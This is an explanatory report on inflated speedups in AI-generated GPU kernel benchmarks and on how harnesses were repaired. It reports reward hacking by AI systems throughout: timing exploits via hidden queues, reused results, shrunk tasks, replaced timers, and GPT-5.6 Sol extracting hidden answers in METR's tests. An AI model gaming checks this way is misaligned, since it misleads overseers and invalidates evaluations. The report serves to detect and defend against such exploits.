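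METR's filter, from February 2025, removed 43 tasks across all three levels, according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab. That is 17% of the benchmark, compared with Sakana's 44% of Levels 1 and 2. METR's criteria covered outputs near zero, outputs that barely changed between random seeds, uniform tensors, and expressions that reduce to a constant. They also covered recurrent networks that kept their internal state between calls, so that the right answer depended on what had run before. Without Claude's judgements, Sakana's list would shrink to 13% of Levels 1 and 2, so most of the gap seems to come from how METR and Sakana treated wasteful baselines, not from disagreement about which outputs are degenerate.

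### What the exclusions did to the average

Sakana's newer system averaged a 3.13x speedup on all 200 tasks, well above the results Baronio and colleagues had reported for their trained model, Kevin. Without the excluded tasks, the average fell to 1.49x. Sakana's researchers conclude that the higher figure came largely from loopholes in KernelBench.

If both figures are arithmetic means, the speedups on all 200 tasks add up to 626, and those on the remaining 112 add up to about 167. The 88 excluded tasks then average 5.2x. The two kernels at 51x and 124x contribute 175 of the 626. Removing only those two tasks would lower the average from 3.13x to about 2.3x, which is about half of the fall.

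The 1.49x comes from a newer system that used different models, including o3 and o4-mini, so it is not a correction of the February results. But it falls within the 1.1x to 2x range that David Ha gave after the apology. It also depends on excluding the 62 tasks that only Claude flagged. Excluding just the 26 tasks with degenerate outputs would probably give a higher average, since the 51x for the diagonal matrix would still be included.

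Progress on these tasks mostly does not lead to faster practical kernels, although Ouyang and colleagues had written that progress on KernelBench translates directly into them. For example, nobody needs the sequence of operations in the softmax task, so a faster way to write the constant is useless.

### Sakana's replacement benchmark

In the same paper, Sakana's researchers introduce robust-kbench, a benchmark meant to close these loopholes. It tests each kernel with several input configurations and several sets of initial network weights, and it measures running time in more than one way. Its tasks come from training a small network on handwritten digits and from running ResNet18 and parts of the Llama language model. For some operations it also tests the backward pass, which computes the gradients needed for training.

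Varying the initial states would repair the group normalization task. If the scales differ between channels, the channels in a group no longer cancel, and the average depends on the input again, provided that a group contains more than one channel. Testing varied shapes would expose the fault in the 51x kernel. But no choice of inputs or weights can repair the softmax task, because the softmax of a single number is always 1, so somebody has to notice the mistake and rewrite the task. The diagonal task needs a better baseline, which also requires human judgement.

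On robust-kbench the speedups are much more modest. The best forward kernels reach about 2.5x over PyTorch's default mode, and backward kernels gain less. The researchers optimized the kernels on one configuration per task and then timed them on other input shapes. The advantage shrank for a layer normalization and for a small layer of the digit network, while kernels for a ResNet block kept theirs. Ouyang and colleagues had deliberately allowed kernels that work for only one shape, so this is not a fault by KernelBench's standards, but a speedup measured on one shape may not carry over to a program that uses many.

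Sakana also added language models that read each kernel before it runs. Compiling and testing a kernel takes at least a minute, so the system generates eight proposals at a time, and three verifiers check them for compilation, memory and numerical errors. Only the four with the best verdicts go on to the GPU. On balanced sets of 30 kernels, the verifiers were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. With samples this small, each figure has a standard error of 7 or 8 percentage points.

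These verifiers save time more than they add safety. They raised the share of valid forward kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. The harness still runs every kernel that gets through, so a verifier's mistake usually wastes one test, and the verifiers offer little protection against a compromised task. The numerical verifier, the least accurate of the three, checks whether a kernel computes the right values, and the 124x kernel does compute them.

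Veit (2026) argues in the preprint *Kernel Contracts* that no existing benchmark, including robust-kbench, specifies what a kernel is supposed to compute. He proposes a written contract for each operation that covers the permitted inputs, the tolerance and the test procedure. Each contract would need one kernel that satisfies it and one that violates it but passes basic tests, to show that the test procedure can tell them apart. This would settle whether the 51x kernel has to handle a width of 4,100, but it would not by itself help with the softmax task, where the constant satisfies any contract that defines correctness as agreement with the reference.

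### Repairs to KernelBench itself

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired the original benchmark and kept more of its tasks than Sakana did. In version 0.1, it replaced a task only when it could find no way to fix it. It kept unusual or redundant operations that METR had flagged if they reflected real use or tested an interesting edge case. In Level 1, it removed multiplications that pushed outputs towards zero and replaced two tasks, one of which computed the product of many random numbers. In Level 2, it reordered steps that cancelled out, such as a softmax after a global mean. In Level 3, it made the internal state of recurrent networks an explicit input and output.

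Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab also enlarged many of the problems. The researcher Tri Dao had pointed out that dozens of them were small enough to run in microseconds on an H100. At that scale, the fixed time needed to launch a kernel can exceed the time it spends calculating. The ReLU task, for example, took 0.013 milliseconds. If 0.010 milliseconds of this was launch overhead, a kernel that calculates twice as fast would take 0.0115 milliseconds, a speedup of only 1.13x. The enlarged task takes 6.97 milliseconds, so the same improvement would give a speedup of almost exactly 2x. The lab aimed for between 1 and 15 milliseconds on every task in Levels 1 and 2.

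The third change is to the random inputs, which KernelBench had drawn from a standard normal distribution, where values beyond 4 or so are rare. A kernel that replaces a curved function with a straight line could be accurate enough near zero and badly wrong further out. The new version can also draw inputs from uniform, exponential and heavy-tailed distributions, which are more likely to expose such errors, but the normal distribution remains the default. The edition of KernelBench in Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations published by the UK government, follows version 0.1 and still tests five random inputs by default, though it adds a check of the kernel's code before scoring.

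### What hardware limits can show

The lab published its hardware-limit calculation alongside these repairs. The calculation gives a minimum time of 0.138 milliseconds for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, assuming perfect use of the chip and no launch overhead. Real kernels should take longer, so the lab advises users to look closely even at a kernel that only approaches the limit.

The diagonal task uses matrices of this size, and Sakana's kernel takes 0.05 milliseconds. That is less than the minimum time for a full product but more than the 0.040 milliseconds needed to read and write the data. The calculation correctly shows that the kernel does not carry out a full multiplication, but a person still has to decide whether it should.

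Exploits can also be too slow for this check to catch. Hari and colleagues calculated a speed limit for each problem and flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than that limit. The check rarely flagged anything, because most kernels that skipped work were still slower than the limit. A language model that separately reviewed the code caught many more.

Physical limits on kernel speed are more useful for judging broad claims. If kernels for 59 KernelBench problems all ran at their limits, their geometric mean speedup over PyTorch would be 7.46x. A few operations with poor baselines can far exceed this average, but typical speedups of 10x to 100x across the 59 problems would be physically impossible.

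### NVIDIA's review of the February kernels

Sakana's original archive stayed online, and Hari and colleagues used it in March 2026 as a comparison for their own system. They chose their 59 problems because the operations matter for modern language models. For each problem, they took the fastest kernel labeled correct in the archive and had a language model review it. If the reviewer found that the kernel avoided the intended computation or merely called PyTorch's own routines, they rejected it and tried the next fastest.

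The archive had no correct kernel for two of the 59 problems. For five more, the reviewer rejected every candidate. Three of these problems ended with kernels that only called PyTorch, and two with kernels that gamed the task. The other 52 problems each had an accepted kernel. The reviewer found nothing wrong with 28 of these kernels and a minor fault in the other 24, such as an assumption about how the data lie in memory. It reviewed 450 kernels, so it rejected nearly 400. Many of the rejections may come from the five problems where no kernel passed, so it is hard to infer how common bad kernels are in the archive as a whole.

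The accepted kernels have a geometric mean speedup of 1.13x. This is lower than the median of 1.34x that Lange and colleagues reported for all 250 tasks, but the two figures use different averages and different tasks. Hari and colleagues relied on Sakana's published speedups and correctness labels and did not run the kernels themselves. A kernel that passed only because of leftover memory could therefore still be among the 52 if the reviewer overlooked the missing part of its output.

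## Speedups produced by faulty or altered timing

A kernel can correctly solve a sensible task and still get a false speedup if the harness mistimes it. This happened with CUDA-L1, a language model for writing kernels that the DeepReinforce team published in July 2025. An early abstract claimed an average speedup of 17.7x over all 250 KernelBench tasks, but the average in a later version is 3.12x.

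In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the model in three stages. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on 2,105 working programs that six language models had written for the benchmark's tasks, then on its own successful programs. In the last stage they used reinforcement learning, with the measured speedup as the reward. The prompts in this stage contain two earlier kernels with their speedups, and the model has to analyse why one is faster before it writes a new kernel. A timing error therefore affects the training through both the reward and the examples.

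### How a second queue hides work from the timer

KernelBench's harness measures the time between a start marker and an end marker in the GPU's main queue. The GPU runs the operations in a queue in order, so anything the candidate adds to the main queue has to run between the markers, but work it adds to another queue can run outside them.

Suppose the reference takes 3.6 milliseconds. A candidate does the same calculation at the same speed, but puts it in a second queue and leaves only a short preparatory step in the main queue.

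| Time (ms) | Main queue | Second queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Start marker, then the short step | Empty |
| 0.1 | Short step still running | Full calculation starts |
| 0.2 | End marker | Calculation still running |
| 3.7 | Empty | Calculation finishes |

The harness reports a speedup of 3.6 ÷ 0.2 = 18x. The result is ready only after 3.7 milliseconds, so the true speedup is 3.6 ÷ 3.7, or about 0.97x. The harness waits 3.7 milliseconds before it moves on, but it doesn't count the last 3.5. Timing the whole procedure with an ordinary clock would have shown the discrepancy.

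If the correctness check waits for the whole GPU to finish before comparing outputs, the result is correct by then and the kernel passes. In a real program, however, the next operation in the main queue could start at 0.2 milliseconds and read an unfinished result. Correct code that uses a second queue makes the main queue wait for it before returning the output. The end marker then waits too, so the measured time is right. Kernels that benefit from this timing fault therefore also contain a synchronization mistake that could produce wrong results in use.

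Li and colleagues found that 82 of their 250 kernels, about a third, appeared faster than they were because the work ran on one stream while the harness timed another. They report that this led to an overall speedup of 18x, which they call entirely artificial. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also lists this among the common exploits on its benchmark.

In the repaired harness, the main queue waits for the candidate's other queues before the end marker. In the example, this moves the end marker to 3.7 milliseconds and lowers the speedup to 0.97x. But the printed code waits only for the candidate's queues on a list, so it would still miss work in any other queue. It also adds the wait that the candidate left out, so a kernel with the synchronization mistake is timed accurately but still counts as correct, whereas a stricter harness would reject it.

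Banning extra queues would also rule out legitimate optimizations, since they let independent operations run at the same time. Li and colleagues list stream management among the ten techniques their model used most often, which suggests that the exploit may have arisen by accident. A model that often uses extra queues will sometimes omit the wait, and reinforcement learning then favours the kernels that omit it. As with Sakana's memory bug, this can happen without the model having any information about the harness.

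Li and colleagues took unusual care to limit random timing errors. They reserved a GPU for each evaluation, timed every candidate for 30 minutes, ran it and the reference in random order, and discarded measurements that varied too much. If a speedup exceeded 3x or was more than twice the previous best, they repeated the measurement on a second GPU and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. None of these precautions would catch the second-queue fault, because a second GPU with its timing markers in the same places would give the same false time. They also tested correctness on 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five, but that would not catch the fault either.

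### From 17.7x to 3.12x

The *CUDA-L1* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, still shows the early abstract directly above the team's comment giving the corrected average.

| | Early abstract | Later abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speedup on the A100, the chip used in training | 17.7x | 3.12x |
| Median on the A100 | Not given | 1.42x |
| Largest on the A100 | 449x | 120x |
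| Mean on the RTX 3090 | 19.0x | 2.50x |
| Mean on the L40 | 16.5x | 3.12x |
| Mean on the H100 | 17.8x | 2.39x |
| Mean on the H20 | 13.9x | 2.37x |

Further down the same page, a commenter writing on behalf of several people who had tested the kernels independently reports that they found serious benchmarking errors and poor baselines in every problem they examined. They listed the second-queue fault and kernels that passed the correctness test with results saved during the warm-up but gave wrong results afterwards. The harness also failed to clear the GPU's caches between runs, so data for later runs could already be in fast memory. Some solutions contained no new CUDA code and only called PyTorch.

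The commenter retested five random problems, fixing the timing and removing optimizations that PyTorch already offers, and found speedups below 1.5x on all five. According to the corrected figures, roughly half of all the kernels should fall below 1.5x, so five random picks would all do so only about 4% of the time. The commenter may have been unlucky or tested early kernels, or the corrected figures may still include much of what the commenter removed.

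The team replied that it had fixed the synchronization issue and added comparisons with torch.compile and with CUDA graphs, a feature that records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it with a single launch. DeepReinforce's blog post *CUDA-L1* (2025) is dated 21 July but contains these comparisons, so the team probably edited it later without changing the date.

Li and colleagues don't say how much of the fall came from each correction. The new baselines can't explain it, because the 3.12x is still measured against the default PyTorch code. The timing fault probably explains most of it, since the 18x they attribute to it is almost the same as the 17.7x they first published. This similarity and the team's later reply both suggest that the fault was still affecting the results when the early abstract appeared, although their statement that they identified the exploit during their "initial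 training procedure" sounds as if they had dealt with it before publication.

By a rough calculation, the fault could account for the whole gap. An average speedup of 17.7x over 250 tasks gives a sum of 4,425. If the 168 unaffected kernels averaged 3.12x, they contributed about 524 of that sum, so the other 82 must have averaged about 48x. That is possible when the timer misses nearly all of a kernel's work. But saved results and reduced task sizes, two other exploits that Li and colleagues report, may also have contributed to the gap.

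### What the corrected average still contains

The new mean is more than twice the median, so a few large results still strongly influence it. One of them is a 64x speedup on the diagonal matrix task, where CUDA-L1 replaces the wasteful reference with one line of ordinary PyTorch and no new CUDA code.

The largest remaining speedup, 120x, comes from another compromised task. Its reference implementation applies a 3D convolution and a normalization, then takes the minimum of each value and a parameter set to zero, so no value is above zero. The next step raises negative values to zero, which makes every output zero, and the final dropout step doesn't change that. DeepReinforce explains that the kernel checks whether the parameter is zero and, if so, skips the whole computation. Without this task and the diagonal one, the mean speedup over the remaining 248 tasks would be about 2.4x.

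One result also explains an inconsistency in the H100 figures. Li and colleagues give a mean speedup of 2.39x on this chip in their abstract, but a table in the same paper gives a mean of 3.85x and a maximum of 368x. Without the 368x result, the mean of the other 249 is 2.39x. DeepReinforce uses the higher mean in its post and concludes that the optimizations work particularly well on recent data-centre chips. That conclusion seems to depend on a single kernel, since without it the H100 does worse than the A100, the L40 and the older RTX 3090.

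The commenter had also objected that some kernels used CUDA graphs while the baseline didn't. DeepReinforce's own LSTM example supports this objection. The optimized version of the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, still calls PyTorch's LSTM routine and runs 3.4x faster, but DeepReinforce found that none of its other changes helped without CUDA graphs. A user could have added CUDA graphs to the original code.

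To make a fairer comparison, the team asked the language model Claude 4 to add CUDA graphs to the references, and obtained results for 229 of them on the A100. Against these, CUDA-L1's median speedup is 1.20x, and it is more than 1% faster on 147 tasks. On the H100 the median is 1.04x. The typical gain over a baseline that also uses CUDA graphs is therefore small, which the A100 mean of 2.81x obscures.

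Li and colleagues also state that their model can apply its skills to kernels it has not seen. But they trained it on the same 250 tasks they report results for, so these averages are not evidence that it can.

### Exploits that change the task or reuse an answer

Two other exploits appeared in CUDA-L1's early training, one that changed task parameters and one that relied on stored information. Each KernelBench task has parameters such as the batch size, the number of inputs a network processes at once. Some generated programs reduced these values, which gave the GPU less work. The timer was accurate in these cases, but the candidate and the reference were solving problems of different sizes.

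Other programs saved their results under the memory address of the input. When a later input had the same address, the program returned the old result without calculating anything. The correctness check usually rejected the old result if the numbers had changed, but a few saved outputs were close enough to the new answers to fall within the tolerance. The exploit is even more useful during timing, because if the harness times repeated runs on one unchanged input, the saved answer is always correct and takes almost no time to return.

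The prompts told the model not to save results or change parameters. Li and colleagues added a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, to examine any kernel whose reward rose sharply, and showed it the three most similar exploits from a database of known cases. It detected over 60% of the exploits, but the model being trained has many chances to get one past it. Baronio and colleagues relied on strict rule-based checks for their own kernel-writing model, which are more predictable but only cover exploits that someone has already thought of.

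Li and colleagues also cap the reward at 1.5, after subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. They justify the 1.5 by saying that a 1.5x speedup is already a significant achievement, but after the division the cap is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If rewards average 1.2x with a standard deviation of 0.4x, the cap is reached at 1.8x. An exploit with an apparent speedup of 100x then gets the same reward as a real 1.8x speedup. The cap keeps one absurd result from dominating training, but the exploit still gets the maximum reward.

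### Agents that can reach the scoring code

A CUDA-L1 kernel that puts work in a second queue leaves the timer unchanged. An AI agent that can run commands and edit files can alter the clock, the tests or the recorded score if the scoring code is on the same machine and the agent has permission to change it. If the agent can only read the files, it may still find the expected answer.

In June 2025 METR published a report on such behaviour, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. MIRI, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, cites it in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) as evidence that reward hacking became increasingly visible in early and mid 2025. MIRI also lists reward hacking rates of 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a version that asked for only methods the task's designer likely intended.

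The increase may be chance. With 20 runs per prompt, for example, it would amount to three extra cases. But the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues similarly concluded that changing the prompt was not enough to stop the timing exploit and that the harness had to change. The 95% figure is also stronger evidence against a simple misunderstanding than anything in the CUDA-L1 case, because the prompt had told the model to use the intended methods.

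Cheating prevented METR (2026) from measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

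METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The resulting scores are invalid for the same reason as a speedup from an altered clock, although neither case involved a timer.

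| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

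The estimate can move this far because the tasks are too short. Suppose a model completes 40% of day-long tasks if cheating runs count as failures, and 65% if they count as successes. In the first case, the model's success rate falls to 50% among the shorter tasks. In the second, it is still above 50% on the longest tasks, so METR has to extrapolate to lengths it never tested.

Each method also has its own bias. Counting cheating runs as failures underestimates a model that could have solved some of the tasks properly, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. All three methods also count undetected cheating as normal success.

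A copied answer is harder to correct for than a false speedup. After Li and colleagues corrected their timer, anyone could rerun an old kernel and get an accurate time. But a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied the answer doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task, so METR would need new runs in an environment where the exploit doesn't work.

METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided. Those scores are not independent evidence, and OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

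### Defences against wrong and altered timers

A timer that is wrong by accident misses the same thing every time, so a change to the harness can fix it. The harness can wait for all queues to finish, clear the caches, and use a new input for each timed run. It can also compare the measured time with an ordinary clock and with the hardware limit. These measures work whether or not the model exploited the fault deliberately, as long as the candidate can't change the harness.

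If the candidate can change the harness, a better timer does not help, because the candidate can change the new timer too. The harness then has to run separately from the candidate, use its own copy of the task's parameters, and keep the clock, tests and expected answers where the candidate cannot read or write them. The candidate should receive only inputs and return only outputs. This would have stopped CUDA-L1 from shrinking its tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol from extracting the expected answer. Separation alone would not have corrected the second-queue fault, because a kernel can put its work in another queue without access to the harness.

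Isolating the candidate program also makes short kernels harder to time. If sending a request to the isolated program and receiving the reply takes 10 milliseconds, a kernel that runs for 0.05 milliseconds accounts for less than 1% of the total. Running the kernel 10,000 times per request increases its total runtime to 500 milliseconds and reduces the overhead to about 2%. The input then has to change between runs, because otherwise the candidate can calculate the answer once and reuse it.

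Reviewing the agent's actions can catch exploits that the separation fails to prevent. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, and METR credits the company with not training the model against that reasoning. Such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggests that people would also notice worse behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

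## What stricter checks found in accepted GPU kernels

People found the memory bug, the compromised tasks and the hidden queues mostly by investigating results that seemed too good. Those discoveries don't show how common such failures are among kernels whose speedups look ordinary. In 2026 several teams searched for them systematically by running stricter harnesses on hundreds or thousands of kernels.

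### Exploits caught at submission

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. They ran AI agents on it in rounds, and the agents in each round could build on valid submissions from the previous one. The harness checked every submission while it ran, and a language model read the code. Together, these checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, which implies a total of about 4,060.

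| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in a lower precision than the task specifies | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a queue that the timer doesn't cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a saved result | 67 | 1.6% |
| Others (if each submission counts once) | 29 | 0.7% |

The 134 submissions that replaced timing functions have no obvious innocent explanation, because a kernel has no use for code that changes the reported time. The hidden queues are more ambiguous. In one case, an agent recorded a CUDA graph, but the kernel ran in a queue that the recording didn't cover. The kernel computed the right output once, while PyTorch was recording, and the harness then timed replays that contained no work. An agent could write this on purpose or by forgetting to specify the kernel's queue.

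The 14.5% is the rate of detected exploit attempts. A weaker harness would have falsely accepted some of these submissions, but Lin and colleagues don't estimate how many. The figure also excludes exploits that their own harness missed. They expect it to miss some because new exploits keep appearing. A person reviews every kernel before it becomes a baseline for the benchmark.

### When lower precision is a fair trade

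Lower precision accounts for 44% of the flagged submissions. These submissions typically convert 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, do the calculation, and convert the result back. Many neural networks tolerate the lost digits, so a programmer who knows the application may reasonably choose the faster version.

In other programs the loss of precision is serious. The 16-bit format FP16 can represent only every second whole number above 2,048. A kernel that keeps its running total in FP16 and adds 4,096 ones, one at a time, gets stuck at 2,048. Random test inputs centred on zero may not reveal the problem, because positive and negative terms keep the total small.

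Lin and colleagues allow a kernel to calculate in lower precision if its inputs and outputs have the required format and its error stays within a tight tolerance. They set the tolerance by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin.

This rule is sensible for checking correctness, but it doesn't make the speed comparison fair. If the baseline has to calculate in full 32-bit precision and the candidate doesn't, much of the speedup may come from using lower precision, which a user could have done without a new kernel.

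### A stronger baseline and hidden inputs

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave the baseline the same freedom by switching on TF32, a mode in which recent NVIDIA chips multiply 32-bit matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. This takes one line of code in PyTorch. The paper also tested correctness on hidden inputs. Under the standard evaluation, the kernels of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43x. With both changes, it fell to 0.88x, so the kernels were on average slower than PyTorch.

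The hidden inputs are the standard ones multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU, the operation that sets negative values to zero. If the input had the shape used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard inputs as random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU also leaves unchanged, so the kernel passed on those inputs with a speedup of 374x.

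The kernel computed ReLU correctly for any other shape, so varying only the shapes, which is one of robust-kbench's defences, would not have caught the fault. Testing with inputs from a normal distribution would have exposed it, since half of them are negative.

The stronger baseline matters most where matrix products and convolutions take up most of the running time. On Level 2, turning on TF32 in the baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden inputs then lowered it only to 0.85x. On Level 1, which has many simple operations like ReLU, the hidden inputs lowered it from 1.37x to 1.17x, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90x. Most of the overall drop therefore comes from correcting the comparison rather than from finding incorrect kernels.

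None of the seven models tested averaged more than 1x on any level, but GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks. A user would keep those kernels and discard the slow ones. If Zhang and colleagues had counted slow results as 1x, as METR does, the average would have been above 1x. The result also depends on the number format. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63x on Level 2 in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the fast matrix hardware by default.

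Each model had five independent attempts per task and received no error messages or timings. Ouyang and colleagues had found that such feedback doubled DeepSeek-R1's success rate on one level of KernelBench. The 0.88x result is therefore not direct evidence against systems such as Sakana's or CUDA-L1, which refine their kernels over many rounds. The problem with the baseline still applies to them, because feedback doesn't change the baseline.

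Zhang and colleagues also had two language models review the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after both changes. Six kernels were flagged by both models, and people who read the code judged four of them to be exploits. Those four are under 1% of the kernels reviewed, but this is a minimum because the count excludes any exploit that only one model flagged.

### Accepted kernels under twelve tests

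In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) looked directly for false acceptances. They took kernels from the training data of Dr. Kernel, a system that writes kernels in the Python-based language Triton. Dr. Kernel's harness had already accepted these kernels. Removing unsuitable tasks and kernels that failed because of the compiler or the researchers' own test environment left 2,638 to check.

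Their verifier applies twelve tests based on the categories in Veit's *Kernel Contracts*. Ten of the tests suit this collection, and some need no numerical tolerance. One of these puts infinities and NaNs in the input and checks that they appear in the same places in the kernel's output as in the reference's. A NaN ("not a number") is the result of an undefined calculation such as 0 ÷ 0. It normally spreads through later calculations, which alerts the programmer that something has gone wrong.

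A kernel can easily lose a NaN by accident. For example, a ReLU kernel might return x if x is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. That comparison is false when x is a NaN, so the kernel returns 0, while PyTorch's ReLU returns the NaN. The standard test doesn't detect this difference because its inputs contain only ordinary numbers.

Another test runs the kernel five times on the same input and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. It also checks whether the kernel reuses one block of memory for all its results. One matrix multiplication kernel did, and Shah and Shrestha attribute its recorded 4.04x speedup to this reuse. A program that called the kernel twice and compared the two products would find them equal, because the second product had overwritten the first.

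A third test changes the shape of the input. Of the kernels to which it applied, 18.1% failed.

Shah and Shrestha report that 1,043 of the 2,638 kernels, or 39.5%, are broken regardless of the tolerance chosen. Without the test that uses infinities and NaNs, which 868 kernels failed, the number falls to 229, or 8.7%. Across all tests, including those that use a tolerance or a new shape, 62.1% of the kernels have at least one fault.

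The 39.5% is therefore mainly a finding about NaNs. Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel should treat NaNs as the PyTorch code it is meant to replace does. In training, a hidden NaN can turn a visible failure into quietly corrupted data. But they concede that a kernel's author may never have intended to support NaNs. The 8.7% is more relevant to someone whose data contain only ordinary numbers, and even that may be too strict a measure. It includes kernels whose results differ slightly between runs because they add numbers in a varying order, as some of PyTorch's own GPU operations do.

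One weakness of the sample is that the data have no column for correctness, so Shah and Shrestha took a recorded speedup to mean that the harness had accepted the kernel. In one case they found a speedup recorded for a kernel whose output their own harness could not read.

They took several steps to show that their verifier was not simply too harsh. It had to reject 19 deliberately broken kernels and accept a correct one. It also accepted seven kernels they had written themselves, after one of its tests led them to add a missing input check. They had used six of the seven to set the tolerances, so only one is an independent control. Finally, they traced 31 disputed cases by hand and judged 16 to be broken, eight to depend on the tolerance, and seven to be outside the scope of the tests.

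Shah and Shrestha also tested 213 kernels that Sakana had labeled correct in its archive. All of them failed at least one test, mostly because they handle only 32-bit numbers, which is all their tasks require. Excluding those failures, 43 kernels still failed, 37 because they didn't work for a new shape. Only one gave wrong values on the varied inputs. This suggests that ordinary kernels in the archive mostly compute the right thing. It is weak evidence about the largest speedups, because the sample was the first suitable kernels in the archive, not the fastest ones.

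A kernel can also pass in isolation and fail inside a real program. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly in production software without changes. Individual kernels ran up to 6.6x faster, but the whole program sped up by at most 1.25x. Some of that loss is unavoidable. If an operation takes 24% of a program's running time, making it 6.6x faster speeds up the program by about 1.25x.

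### Repairing a harness by attacking it

These studies tested kernels against checks that people had designed. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language models to find and repair faults in a harness. One model, the hacker, tries to pass the harness without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second model, the fixer, changes the harness to block the exploit. A third, the solver, then attempts the task without cheating. If the solver fails, the program discards the repair and gives the fixer a record of what went wrong. The cycle repeats until the hacker finds no more exploits or the budget runs out.

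Before building this, Zhong and colleagues measured how many tasks needed it. They took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works through a computer's command line, and told three leading models to look for shortcuts. The models found exploits in 323 tasks, or 16%, without being able to read the test code. One task asks for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The harness checks the resolutions by running a standard program that lists them, and a model replaced that program with a script that printed the three resolutions.

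A language model classified each successful attempt as an exploit or not. Zhong and colleagues checked its labels by hand for 49 tasks and found no errors. The 16% is the share of tasks that a model can exploit when told to try. It doesn't show how often models do so unprompted, and a stronger model might find exploits in more tasks.

On KernelBench, the hacker could read the harness and found exploits that are hard to guess without reading it. For one task, it searched the computer's memory for the reference implementation and added useless matrix multiplications to it. This slowed the baseline against which speedup is measured, so the harness reported a speedup of 93,862x.

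Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one they had used as hacker and fixer. The model carried out exploits from published reports, devised its own attacks, and wrote legitimate kernels.

| KernelBench harness | Known exploits that succeed | Gemini's own attacks that succeed | Honest kernels that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
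| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After the loop, then relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The middle row shows why the choice of solver matters. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the reference implementation as the solver instead of a language model. The reference is ordinary PyTorch and never uses the standard command for loading new CUDA code. When the fixer blocked that command along with the exploits, the reference still passed, so the loop did not detect the problem. The final harness stopped every attack, but only by rejecting every submitted kernel.

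They repaired this by showing the fixer the legitimate kernels it had blocked and asking it to relax the rules. The final harness stayed secure after this change, but an earlier version did not. After five rounds, that version blocked all of Gemini's own attacks, but relaxing the same two rules let 61% of them through. Much of its apparent security came from rules that blocked legitimate kernels as well as attacks.

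The 0% is also narrow because an attack counted as successful only if it reached a speedup of at least 12x. An exploit that made a slow kernel appear 3x faster would not appear in the table. All these tests used one task, multiplying two square matrices. That is reasonable for faults in the timer or the comparison, which all KernelBench tasks share. But the loop could not repair a task whose correct output is always zero, because that fault is in the task itself.

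The method worked less well on 77 command-line tasks, many of which have their own tests. After the repairs, Gemini's own attacks succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%, and known exploits succeeded 39% of the time, down from 50%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, the fixer had added a test that compared the solution's gradients with a reference. The test blocked faked results but also rejected solvers that had legitimately changed the formula.

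### Rejecting correct kernels

A false rejection is harder to notice than a false acceptance because nobody publishes or retests the speedup. It discards a good candidate during a search, and in reinforcement learning it teaches the model to avoid correct code.

Timing can also cause false rejections. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a team that retested every speedup it had claimed because KernelBench's own check was insufficient. The team's new timing loop paused between runs, which let the GPU's clock speed drop and made a kernel look slower than it was. As a result, the team mistakenly withdrew a real speedup.

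Lin and colleagues knowingly accept some false rejections. They forbid extra queues even for legitimate uses, because the large operations they care about seldom benefit from them.

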